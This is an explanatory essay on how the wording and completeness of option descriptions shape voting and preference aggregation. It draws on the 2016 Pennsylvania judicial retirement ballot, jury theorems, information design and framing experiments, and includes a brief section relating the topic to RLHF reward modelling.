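# How the encoding of alternatives constrains preference elicitation and aggregation

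## What is an encoding of an alternative, and what can it change?

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want or judge best, and preference aggregation means combining their answers into one decision. Elections do both, and so do expert panels and companies that train AI systems on human ratings. People respond to a description of the options, such as a question on a ballot, a list of features, or a text on a screen. An *alternative* is one of the real options, and an *encoding* is the map from alternatives to the descriptions people get. Social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, has mostly been about how to combine the answers. The encoding comes before the answers, and it can matter as much as the choice of voting rule.

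### A retirement age in Pennsylvania

In 2016 Pennsylvania voted on whether to raise the mandatory retirement age for state judges from 70 to 75. Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Judicial Retirement Age Amendment (2016)* prints both ballot texts. The text drafted for the April primary proposed retirement at the end of the year in which a judge turns 75, "instead of the current requirement that they be retired" at 70. The legislature then postponed the vote to November, and the November text left out the comparison with the current limit. A "yes" to either text would have enacted the same amendment, but a voter who did not know about the existing limit could easily have mistaken the November question for a proposal to introduce one.

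That autumn the Franklin & Marshall College Poll asked 813 registered voters the question in one of three forms, assigned at random. The pollster Berwood Yost, in *Ballot Initiatives*, reports that 64% said "yes" to the November text, 45% to the April text and 37% to an everyday-language version that the pollsters wrote. With about 270 people in each group, the 19-point gap between the two official texts is more than four standard errors on the simplest calculation. The 8-point gap between the April text and the everyday version is closer to two, so chance may account for some of it. Yost attributes the larger gap to the missing number.

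Some counties had no time to take the question off their April ballots, so almost 2.4 million people voted on the April text in a tally without legal force, and 49.01% of them said "yes". In November 51.09% did, and the amendment passed. The randomised poll is better evidence of the wording's effect, because different people turned out on the two days and, as WHYY's *A Pa. ballot question's perplexing election rehearsal* pointed out, nobody knew how many April voters had heard of the postponement. But the November margin was so thin that a wording effect one tenth as large as the poll's would have been enough to reverse the result.

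Yost suspects that the November result was much closer than 64% because voters had learned from weeks of news what the disputed text left out. A lapse in Fresno County, California, gives this some support. The county printed the old text of two state propositions after a court had ordered changes, while the rest of the state printed the new text. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* compared the results and found that wording affected a measure's success when the measure was relatively obscure.

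In *Sprague v. Cortes* (2016), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania split three to three on whether the November text was misleading, which left the text on the ballot. Justice Baer argued that it repeated the proposed constitutional language exactly, and that an official explanation posted at polling places gave the current retirement age. Justice Todd answered that a reasonable reader could only take it as creating a retirement age for the first time. Both can be right about the facts, because a description can be accurate in every word and still leave people judging something other than what they are deciding.

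Texas election law has separate words for an alternative and its encoding. A "measure" is the proposal put to the voters, and a "proposition" is the wording that identifies it on the ballot. The Fourteenth Court of Appeals relied on these definitions in *Brown v. Blum* (1999), a dispute over a 1997 vote in Houston. Petitioners wanted to bar the city from discriminating or granting "preferential treatment" by race or sex, but the city council wrote a ballot text about ending "affirmative action for women and minorities". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Houston Thinks Globally in OK of Preferences*, as many as 70% of voters backed the measure in polls that presented it as a ban on discrimination, and about 47.5% did when the text mentioned affirmative action. The measure lost by 55% to 45%, though the newspaper also attributes the defeat to the mayor's campaign against it and a high minority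 turnout. The court accepted that wording might decide such votes but upheld the result, because the legal test was fair notice and the law presumes that voters know what the measure contains.

### The chain from alternative to outcome

A collective decision passes through six links.

1. There is a set *A* of alternatives. In Pennsylvania it had two members, a constitution with a limit of 75 and one with a limit of 70.
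2. An encoding *e* gives each alternative *a* a description *e*(*a*), taken from some set *D* of possible descriptions.
3. Each person forms a judgement about *e*(*a*). What the same person would judge of *a* under a full and accurate description is their *true judgement*, and it may be different.
4. Each person *i* turns the judgement into a ballot *b*ᵢ, which may be a tick, a ranking or a score.
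5. The ballots together make a *profile*, (*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ), and an *aggregation rule* *f* turns the profile into a collective choice.
6. Somebody carries out the alternative for which the winning description stood.

The rule at link 5 takes only people's responses to *e*(*a*) as input, not *a* itself. Link 6, however, puts *a* itself into effect. Pennsylvanians judged a sentence with one number in it, and the state then enacted an amendment that replaced one number with another. An encoding *e* is *coarse* where it gives several alternatives the same description, and finer where it gives them different ones. Ballots cannot distinguish between alternatives that share a description.

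Textbooks usually skip link 2. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) has the standard starting point: a finite set of voters, a finite set *A*, and ballots that rank the members of *A* directly. This assumes that everyone knows what each alternative is. The simplification is reasonable, and most of the theory of voting rules depends on it.

### Three rules and one theorem

Suppose eleven friends are choosing between a film, a concert and a restaurant, and rank them like this:

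| Number of friends | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | film | concert | restaurant |
| 4 | concert | restaurant | film |
| 2 | restaurant | film | concert |

*Plurality* counts first places only. The film wins with five.

The *Borda count* gives an alternative one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. The concert gets 2 points from each of four friends and 1 from each of five, for a total of 13. The film gets 12 and the restaurant 8, so the concert wins.

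*Pairwise majority* compares the alternatives two at a time. The film beats the concert by 7 to 4, the concert beats the restaurant by 9 to 2, and the restaurant beats the film by 6 to 5. These results form a *Condorcet cycle*, in which every alternative loses to another. The majority therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each friend does.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no rule can turn every possible profile of rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions: the group prefers *x* to *y* whenever every member does, its ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how members rank those two, and no single member dictates the result. Pairwise majority fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the second condition because a voter's opinion of the restaurant can change whether the film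 or the concert comes out ahead.

Arrow's theorem doesn't explain the Pennsylvania case, because the difficulty it identifies doesn't arise in a vote between two alternatives. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that works for every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively to added support. Pennsylvania used majority rule on the kind of question where it works best, and the answer still changed with the wording.

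Arrow's theorem takes the set of alternatives as given. Amendola and Settepanella (2018), in *Modularity and Optimality in Social Choice*, object to this with an example similar to the one above. They write that when friends choose between a film, a concert and a restaurant, the words are labels for bundles of details (where, when, with whom), and people are unlikely to have settled preferences until someone specifies those details.

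Leaving one fact off the ballot can change the result as much as changing the voting rule. Suppose the only film showing lasts three hours, but the ballot just says "film". If they knew the length, two of the five friends who ranked the film first would instead rank the concert first, the restaurant second and the film last. The concert would then have six of the eleven first places. It would beat the film by 6 to 5 and the restaurant by 9 to 2, and its Borda score would be 15, against 10 and 8 for the other two. All three rules would pick the concert, and there would no longer be a cycle.

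### What there is to recover

We can claim that an encoding loses something only if we specify what a perfect procedure would have found. There are two candidates for this benchmark, and they need different tests.

One is what people would prefer if they were fully informed, or the profile of true judgements. This is the natural target for questions of taste or values, such as the evening out and arguably the retirement age. Expressed preferences can be a poor guide to it even when everyone agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two men who both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off, because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Their preference is unanimous but rests on beliefs that cannot both be true. Arrow's condition that the group should follow a unanimous preference seems much harder to justify here, because "fight" describes a gamble whose odds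 both men have misjudged.

The other target is a correct answer that exists regardless of anyone's opinion, such as whether the defendant committed the crime or whether a technology is safe. Grossi shows how to treat such a vote as statistical estimation, in which each voter observes a true ranking imperfectly and the rule selects the ranking most likely to have produced the ballots. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right with the same probability *p* above one half, and voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With *p* at 0.6, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

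A shared description also does the most damage where the theorem applies. If the text everyone reads is misleading enough to push *p* down to 0.4, the majority of the same 101 voters is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it even less likely to be right. A milder slant can also do harm, because people who work from the same faulty text tend to make the same mistake. Their errors are then no longer independent, and adding voters doesn't cancel out the mistake they share.

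A procedure can do well on one target without doing well on the other. Fully informed people may still be wrong about a matter of fact, and a badly described option that wins may happen to be the right one.

### Misdescribed options and insincere voters

Social choice theorists use "misrepresentation" in a different sense, to mean submitting a false ranking to get a better result. In the original profile, the concert wins the Borda count by 13 to 12. If two of the film's supporters falsely rank the concert last, the concert's score drops to 11 and the film wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-dictatorial rule that always names a single winner, and under which at least three alternatives can win, can be manipulated this way in some profile.

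In that case the voter knows what the options are but casts a ballot that differs from their judgement, so the fault lies at link 4. When an alternative is misdescribed, the ballot matches the voter's judgement, and the fault lies at links 2 and 3. Remedies for one fault do not fix the other. A rule that gives voters no reason to lie, such as the majority vote between two options that Pennsylvania used, will still collect honest answers to a misleading question.

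### Four things one can do to a description

Whoever writes the descriptions can leave out facts, as the November text left out the number 70, or distort them. They can also keep the stated facts and change only the wording. Each such version is a *frame*. The Houston texts are close to being two frames of one measure, but Edward Blum, who led the petition, argued in court that voters understood "affirmative action" and "preferential treatment" as different things. It is often hard to tell whether a change in wording also changes the content.

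A third possibility is to split a decision into separate questions, collect a judgement on each and combine the answers. The last is to change the number of entries, either by listing near-identical versions of one alternative separately or by merging distinct alternatives under one heading.

Amendola and Settepanella describe a mathematical model of this power to package. In the model, an authority that bundles and unbundles the same set of elements may be able to determine what the group chooses. They consider this power greater than the better-known power to set the order in which options come to a vote. Their claim applies to choices whose elements depend on one another, which include most policy packages and party platforms.

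### The same chain in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits AI systems to human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats this as a form of voting in which the alternatives are pairs of a prompt and an answer, the raters are the voters, and the fitted reward model is the aggregation rule.

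The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If *r*(*a*) is the score of answer *a*, the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *a*′ is

P(*a* preferred to *a*′) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*a*′))).

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. An answer that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 about 73% of the time, and so should a 7 against a 6. Equal scores give 50%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

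The formula treats variation between choices as noise around one shared scale. If 73 of 100 raters firmly prefer one answer and 27 just as firmly prefer the other, the fitted gap is about 1, the same as if all 100 shared one preference and chose against it 27% of the time. Dai and Fleisig remark that RLHF research has concentrated on predicting scores for new answers, which is reasonable only if raters do not seriously disagree.

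They also list ways in which RLHF differs from an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter knows all of them. In RLHF the possible answers are endless, each rater sees only a few, and the reward model must score answers that no human has judged. The encoding can therefore affect both the raters' judgments and the reward model's scores. Raters judge the text on their screen, where an invented citation looks much like a real one to somebody who does not check it. The reward model works from a learned vector, a list of numbers that represents the text, so its score for an unseen answer depends on which judged answers have similar vectors.

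## What can no voting rule recover from a wrong or incomplete description?

In 2016, a Pennsylvanian who wanted judges to retire earlier had reason to vote "yes" if the state had no retirement age, because the amendment would create one, but "no" if judges already had to retire at 70. The November ballot text did not say which was the case. Voters who relied only on that text would have voted the same way in either case, so no method of counting their votes could have shown which outcome they wanted.

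### The same ballots in two different worlds

Let *s* and *s*′ be two possible states of the world such that each alternative has the same description in both. Assume that each ballot depends only on the descriptions and on things that are the same in both states, such as the voter's tastes and general knowledge.

1. Every voter then casts the same ballot in *s* as in *s*′, so the profile is the same.
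2. An aggregation rule is a function of the profile, so it selects the same alternative in both states.
3. If the right choice is *x* in *s* and *y* in *s*′, the rule errs in at least one of them.

This holds for any rule and any number of voters, even if they vote strategically or discuss the question first, because no voter has information that differs between the states. Drawing lots doesn't help either, because a lottery has the same odds in *s* as in *s*′. Its chances of being right in the two states add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is right at most half the time. The argument also applies to raters who see only part of what an AI system did.

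Correcting a false description takes knowledge from outside the ballots. Suppose a manufacturer always labels unsafe products "safe" and safe ones "unsafe". The swap destroys no information, so an official who knew of it could reverse every vote and get the right result. An official who didn't know couldn't distinguish an honest label on a safe product from a swapped label on an unsafe one, because both read "safe". If the "state of the world" includes how the manufacturer chose the label, these are two states with the same description, and the earlier argument applies.

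The assumption about ballots is the most likely to fail in practice. Voters often know things that the description omits, as Yost suspects many Pennsylvanians did by November. If some ballots vary with the omitted fact, the profiles differ between the two states of the world, and a rule may be able to use the difference.

### A drug with no safety record

Suppose a group must decide whether to adopt a drug. The drug is worth +10 to each member if it is safe and −20 if it is not, and going without it is worth 0. Everyone knows that 70% of such drugs are safe, but the description of this one omits whether it is safe. The expected value of adopting it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so every member votes for it. The group is right 70% of the time, regardless of its size.

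The voters have reasoned correctly from the description they were given. Adopting the drug is their best available policy, because rejecting every such drug would be right only 30% of the time and would be worth 0. If they knew whether each drug was safe, they would adopt only the safe ones, and the average value would be 0.7 × 10 = 7. The omission lowers the average value of each decision by 6 for each member, and changing the voting rule cannot recover any of that loss.

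The size of voters' errors matters as well as their frequency. If an unsafe drug is worth −40 instead, the expected value is −5 and voters reject it. They are then right only 30% of the time, but rejection is sensible because refusing a safe drug does much less harm than taking an unsafe one. Now suppose every such drug is described as safe. Voters who believe this adopt them all and lose 5 on average, whereas they would have stayed at 0 if the descriptions had left out safety. Voters who believe a false statement see no reason to consider the odds, as they could if they knew the fact was missing.

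### Jurors who share the same evidence

In the drug example, each voter is right with probability 0.7. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority in a large group of such voters should almost always be right if their errors are independent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why independence fails when people base their judgments on a common source.

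Condorcet's model suits a jury whose members each find a separate clue at the scene of the crime, so that the truth causes each vote directly and each additional juror adds a clue. In a courtroom, jurors all see the same body of evidence, and the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help you predict the eleventh.

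Dietrich and List assume that votes depend on the truth only through the evidence, and that jurors err independently once the evidence is fixed. They also assume that each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with an ideal observer, who reads the evidence as well as anyone could. The ideal observer can still be wrong, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Let *q* be the probability that the ideal reading of the evidence is correct, and *M* the probability that a majority arrives at that reading. With an odd number of jurors who are equally good at reading any evidence, and the same *q* for the guilty and the innocent,

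P(majority is right) = *qM* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *M*).

As the jury grows, *M* approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches *q*. The majority converges on the answer the evidence supports, which is correct only as often as the evidence is sound.

The same formula applies to the drug. Suppose voters are bad at weighing odds, so each has only a 60% chance of recognizing that adoption is the better bet. A single voter is then right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters recognizes the better bet about 98% of the time and is right about 69% of the time. Adding a hundred voters corrects nearly all the reasoning errors but cannot push accuracy above 70%.

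For the same reason, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and each of twelve jurors has a 60% chance of being right. If the jurors have independent evidence and all vote "guilty", the probability of guilt is above 99%. If they instead share evidence that points to the truth 90% of the time, and each has a 60% chance of reading it correctly, the probability is about 89%. It can't exceed 90%, however many jurors agree. A court that required 95% certainty could not convict on this evidence even if ten million jurors were unanimous, as in Dietrich and List's example.

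Earlier models allowed for jurors who follow opinion leaders or belong to a few schools of thought. Dietrich and List point out that in those models a majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, only more slowly, provided the votes are not too strongly correlated. Shared evidence changes the limit that the majority's probability of being right approaches. A later review, *Jury theorems*, concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications, and that theorems implying it have misled the debate about democracy.

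Dietrich and List's model covers omissions and falsehoods in a shared description, as long as most people would read that description as an ideal observer does. If an equivalent wording leads most readers to depart from the ideal reading, the model no longer applies, and the majority can do worse than *q*.

### Shared and independent errors

Shared and independent errors affect a majority vote differently, even when individual accuracy is the same. Suppose each voter in the drug example has a private test that gives the correct result 70% of the time, for safe and unsafe drugs alike. A voter whose test comes out "safe" should put the chance of safety at about 84% and vote for the drug. After an "unsafe" result, the chance is 50% and the expected value is −5, so the voter should reject it. Each voter is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of 101 such voters is right more than 99.99%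 of the time because their errors are independent.

Real electorates are likely to include both voters who rely on the description alone and voters who have other evidence. Suppose 31 of the 101 voters have only the description and always vote for the drug, while the other 70 follow their private tests. If the drug is unsafe, about 21 of the 70 will get a false "safe" result. The drug then gets 52 votes on average, and the majority adopts it about two times in three. In a very large electorate, the majority will almost always adopt unsafe drugs once more than two sevenths of the voters rely on the description alone, so a shared omission can decide the result even when it affects well under half of the voters.

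Here, though, requiring 66 votes would work better than simple majority. Because of the private tests, a safe drug gets about 80 votes and an unsafe one about 52, so this threshold would separate them almost perfectly. Under simple majority, that information is wasted. Whoever sets the threshold must know roughly how many voters have only the description to go on, and a single vote count doesn't reveal this.

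### The closest model of misdescribed options

Little work seems to address this problem directly, and most results relevant to misdescribed options come from neighbouring problems. It is hard to find models of what a voting rule can still recover when all voters rank the options from the same faulty text, though such models may exist under another name.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) studies a closely related problem, votes between two alternatives when voters' information is systematically biased. In its running example, the members of a university department each interview a job candidate separately, then vote to accept or reject. Suppose that every member would want a strong candidate and nobody would want a weak one, but interviews are harsh, so a strong candidate impresses only 40% of members and a weak one 20%. If members vote on their impressions, the majority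 rejects every candidate, including the strong ones whom all members would want if they knew the truth.

The profile still distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones, because 40% of members report a good impression of a strong candidate and only 20% do so for a weak one. Schoenebeck and Tao recover this information by also asking members to predict what their colleagues will report. If strong and weak candidates are equally common, a member with a good impression should expect about 33% of colleagues to share it, and a member with a bad impression should expect about 29% to report a good one. Both predictions fall between 20% and 40%, so the department can accept a candidate whenever good impressions are more common than predicted. Drazen Prelec and colleagues introduced this "surprisingly popular" method for questions in which respondents have no stake. Schoenebeck and Tao extend it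 to voters who care about the outcome, and prove that no group of them can gain appreciably by misreporting.

Their method requires voters to know how often interviews mislead, and what share of their colleagues would accept or reject the candidate regardless of quality. They show that without common knowledge of those shares, no mechanism can both resist manipulation and reliably find what the majority would want. The interviews must also be separate. If the whole department had read the same slanted reference letter, every member would correctly expect the others to have the same impression. The reports would then match expectations, and the method could not infer the slant from them.

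### Votes as noisy copies of the truth

Another approach assumes nothing about where errors come from and limits only their size. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, compare an election to a message sent many times over a noisy telephone line so that the receiver can reconstruct it from the damaged copies. The message is a true ranking of the alternatives, and each vote is a damaged copy.

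We can measure the error in a ranking by its *Kendall tau distance* from the true ranking, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings put in opposite order. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if we know the votes lie at an average distance of at most *t* from the truth, we can always find a ranking within 2*t* of the truth, regardless of how many voters there are or how the errors are distributed.

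The proof uses only the triangle inequality, the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Call a ranking a candidate if its average distance from the votes is at most *t*. The true ranking is a candidate by assumption. For each vote, a candidate's distance from the true ranking is at most its distance from the vote plus the vote's distance from the true ranking. Averaged over all votes, each of these two distances is at most *t*, so every candidate lies within 2*t* of the true ranking. The ranking with the smallest average distance from the votes is also a candidate, because its average is no larger than the true ranking's. Choosing it therefore guarantees a result within 2*t* of the true ranking, even when *t* is unknown.

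If two of five votes are *a b c* and the other three are *a c b*, *b a c* and *c a b*, the ranking *a b c* has the smallest average distance from the votes, 0.8. If we know that *t* is at most 1.5, the true ranking could be *a b c*, *a c b* or *b a c*. Choosing *a b c* then puts at most one pair in the wrong order, which is better than the general guarantee.

In the worst case, however, no rule can do better than 2*t*. Suppose half the voters report *a b c* and the other half *c b a*. Each of the six possible rankings is then at an average distance of 1.5 from the votes, so if *t* = 1.5, any of them could be the truth. Whatever ranking a rule returns, the truth may be its exact reverse, which differs from it on all 3 pairs, a distance of 2*t*. As in the indistinguishability argument, several truths are consistent with the same profile. Procaccia and colleagues prove such lower bounds, up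 to rounding, for Kendall tau and three other common distances. Their bounds hold for errors up to a certain size, and they require a larger electorate when the number of voters is odd.

The result allows any pattern of errors, so it covers shared misdescriptions as well as independent mistakes, but it gives little protection against shared ones. Suppose a false description moves the worst of ten options to the top of every ballot. Each vote then has nine pairs in the wrong order, so *t* is 9 and the guarantee allows 18 wrong pairs out of 45. The rule will return the unanimous ranking, with the worst option first. In the two-option drug vote, every ballot is wrong when the drug is unsafe, so *t* is 1. The guarantee is then empty, because two rankings of two options can differ on at most one pair.

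The value of *t* must also be estimated, and Procaccia and colleagues suggest inferring it from the votes or from historical data. On two real datasets, their rules beat many established ones as long as the supplied value was a reasonable overestimate. Votes can mislead about *t* when people share a description, because unanimous ballots look the same whether everyone is right or everyone has made the same mistake. Past cases with known answers are safer if their descriptions were of similar quality.

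### When voters misjudge what options are worth

Rankings can lead to bad choices even when every description is perfect. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between *a* and *b*, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of *a*. Supporters of *a* get a value of 1 from it and 0 from *b*, while supporters of *b* get 100 from it and 0 from *a*. Total welfare is 50 under *a* but would have been 5,000 under *b*, a ratio of 100. A rule's *distortion* is the largest value this ratio can take over all the preferences that voters might have. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) starts from the fact that distortion has no upper limit for any non-random rule that uses only rankings. In the example, the ratio grows without limit as the value that supporters of *a* get from *a* approaches 0.

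They show that the limit returns if voters give some weight to the common good. A voter with *public spirit* γ ranks options by

(1 − γ) × own value + γ × average value to all voters.

A voter who cares about public welfare but still ranks *a* above *b*, when *b* is far better for the public, must benefit a lot from *a* personally. If half the voters rank them this way, *a* cannot be worthless overall. When every voter gives public welfare a weight γ of at least one half, the better of two options has at most 3 times the total welfare of the majority winner.

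Flanigan and colleagues then let voters get the values wrong. Each voter may overestimate what an option is worth to them by a factor of up to δ, and what it is worth to the public by a factor of up to η. Voters may also give the common good more weight for some options than for others. For a majority vote between two options, their general bound on the ratio becomes

2δ(1 − γ)/γ + η/γ,

where γ is now the lowest weight that any voter gives to the common good. With γ at one half and values off by a factor of up to two, the limit is 8. One might have expected a small error to tip a close vote and cause an enormous loss. The bound rules this out, because if an option wins on slightly inflated estimates, its true value can't be very far below the estimate.

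The errors need not be independent, so the result covers a brochure that exaggerates a policy's benefits to everybody, but not an omission that hides a fatal flaw. The model doesn't allow negative values, so we can fit the drug into it by adding 20 to every payoff. An unsafe drug is then worth 0, no treatment 20 and a safe drug 30. Voters who know only the odds value the drug at 21. If its true value is 0, no finite factor accounts for the error, so the bound gives no limit. If the unsafe drug were worth 1 instead, the factor would be about 21 and the bound would limit the loss ratio to about 85, while the actual ratio would be 20. The factor also depends on where we put zero, which makes it an awkward measure of how badly a description has misled people.

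The bound also requires public spirit. If every voter cares only about their own payoff, γ is 0 and there is no bound, however accurate the descriptions are.

### Descriptions designed to win a vote

The gaps in the description have so far been accidental, but they can also be deliberate. *Information design* studies how someone with a stake in a decision would choose what the decision-makers learn. Voters already adopt the original drug, given its 70% chance of being safe, so a promoter's best strategy is to say nothing.

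Now suppose only half of such drugs are safe. The expected value is −5, so voters would reject the drug if the promoter said nothing, and the promoter has to offer some evidence. A perfect test would win approval half the time. But the promoter can choose a laxer test that passes every safe drug and half of the unsafe ones, so that 50% of all drugs are safe and pass, and 25% are unsafe and pass. Two thirds of the drugs that pass are then safe, so a drug that passes has an expected value of exactly 0, and voters are just willing to accept it. The promoter wins approval 75% of the time, while voters gain nothing on average from the test. A perfect test would have been worth +5 to them.

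The voters in this example know exactly how lax the test is and reason correctly about it. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, make the same generous assumptions about a group of voters, and find that disagreement within the group makes matters worse. Their simplest case has three voters, three equally likely states and a proposal with these payoffs:

| Voter | State *a* | State *b* | State *c* |
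|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Rejecting the proposal gives everyone 0. With no information, each voter expects −0.3 from the proposal and votes against it. With full information, two of the three know they will lose, so the proposal fails again. But a politician who wants it passed can arrange an inquiry that rules out one of the two false states at random. If the inquiry rules out *c*, A and B each see an even chance of +1.1 or −1. They expect to gain 0.05 on average, so they vote for the proposal and outvote C. If the inquiry rules out a different state, a different pair votes for the proposal for the same reason. The proposal therefore always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

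Everything the voters learn in this example is true. Extra information cannot, on average, make a single voter who reasons correctly worse off, but it can harm a group because each finding creates a new majority at the expense of whoever is left out. A finer encoding is therefore not always safer than a coarse one, unless it is fine enough to show people what they are really choosing.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority an inquiry designed in this way makes at most a minority of voters strictly better off. It can make a majority strictly worse off, even when all voters would agree if they knew the facts. Requiring unanimity prevents this. In the example the three payoffs sum to −0.9 in every state, so at least one voter always expects to lose and will veto the proposal. A higher threshold can also force the politician to commission a more revealing inquiry, since more voters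 must approve. If voters agree on which states make the proposal better and would all make the same choice under full information, each does at least as well under unanimity as under any lower threshold. When their interests conflict, a high threshold can block proposals that would have benefited most of them.

These results apply when someone discloses information selectively but honestly, and everyone can see the method they use. A ballot text that omits a number without saying so doesn't meet that condition, and its readers may not know to discount it.

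Alonso and Câmara's voters have no information of their own. In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) study a large electorate in which each voter holds an independent private clue about the state. Without interference, such an election produces the outcome that fully informed voters would choose. They prove that an interested party can still bring about any outcome, even the wrong choice in every state, by sending voters private messages with correlated errors.

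Heese and Lauermann's construction relies on strategic voters, who know that a vote matters only if the others are nearly tied. Usually every voter receives a true message, but occasionally almost everyone receives an empty message and a few people receive a false one. In the equilibrium, a near tie suggests that most people received the empty message. Anyone with an informative message therefore concludes that, if their vote matters, the message is probably false, and votes against it. In the usual case all the messages are true, so the majority votes for the wrong option. There may be other equilibria, and this one requires sophisticated reasoning from voters, although Heese and Lauermann give numerical examples in which the scheme still works when a large share of people simply vote for what they think best.

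Heese and Lauermann's model is more reassuring about public messages, such as ballot texts. A public message shifts every voter's starting beliefs, but in a large election voters' combined private information still produces the right result unless the message has removed all doubt. This requires voters to have independent information about the fact the text omits and to use it strategically. The 19-point gap between Pennsylvania's two official texts suggests that many of the people polled either lacked such information or did not use it.

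## Why do people judge one option differently under two descriptions?

No voting rule can distinguish two states of the world that share one description. The reverse problem arises when one alternative has two descriptions that state the same facts, because people may vote differently depending on which one they read. The two Pennsylvania texts did not quite fit this case, since one gave a number that the other left out, but psychologists have written pairs that fit it better.

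### The disease problem and the lung cancer problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first was chosen by 72%. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first.

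Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for less the further the outcome is from that point. Suppose subjective value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8, so people prefer the sure programme. The second text makes "nobody dies" the reference point. The 400 certain deaths then count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as about −16, so people prefer the gamble. If value were proportional to lives, the programmes would be equally attractive under both texts. Their full account, prospect theory, also replaces probabilities with decision weights, but the curve alone is enough to reverse this choice.

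Barbara McNeil and colleagues ran a medical version, published as *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. One set of figures looked like this:

| Of 100 people treated | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
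| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Other respondents saw the same figures expressed as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the survival frame, 18% of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality frame. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. They suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

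McNeil's team also varied whether respondents knew which treatment was which, and whether they saw survival odds or life expectancy. Both changes affected choices too, but neither is purely a change of frame, because naming a treatment adds information and life expectancy is a different statistic.

Later work suggests that the disease effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants in all, and found a standardised effect of about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 in the original. If choices centre on an even split, 0.6 corresponds to a gap of roughly 27 percentage points, which is smaller than the original 50 but still large enough to decide most referendums.

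The effects also do not depend on the questions being hypothetical. In one of the 1981 experiments, one participant in ten played for real money. Tversky and Kahneman told 85 people that they had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and asked them to choose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they reached it. Of these, 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two gambles with the probabilities of the two stages multiplied together, but 42% chose the $30 gamble.

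### What people weigh depends on how finely it is divided

Many public decisions, on energy or traffic for instance, use a scoring method in which people state how much each *attribute* of the options matters. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i* and *v*ᵢ is how well an option does on it, the option's total is

*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

with weights that add up to 1. Dividing "environment" into "pollution" and "scenery" should leave the combined weight of the two parts equal to the weight of the whole.

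Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This bias appeared with several methods of asking for weights, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

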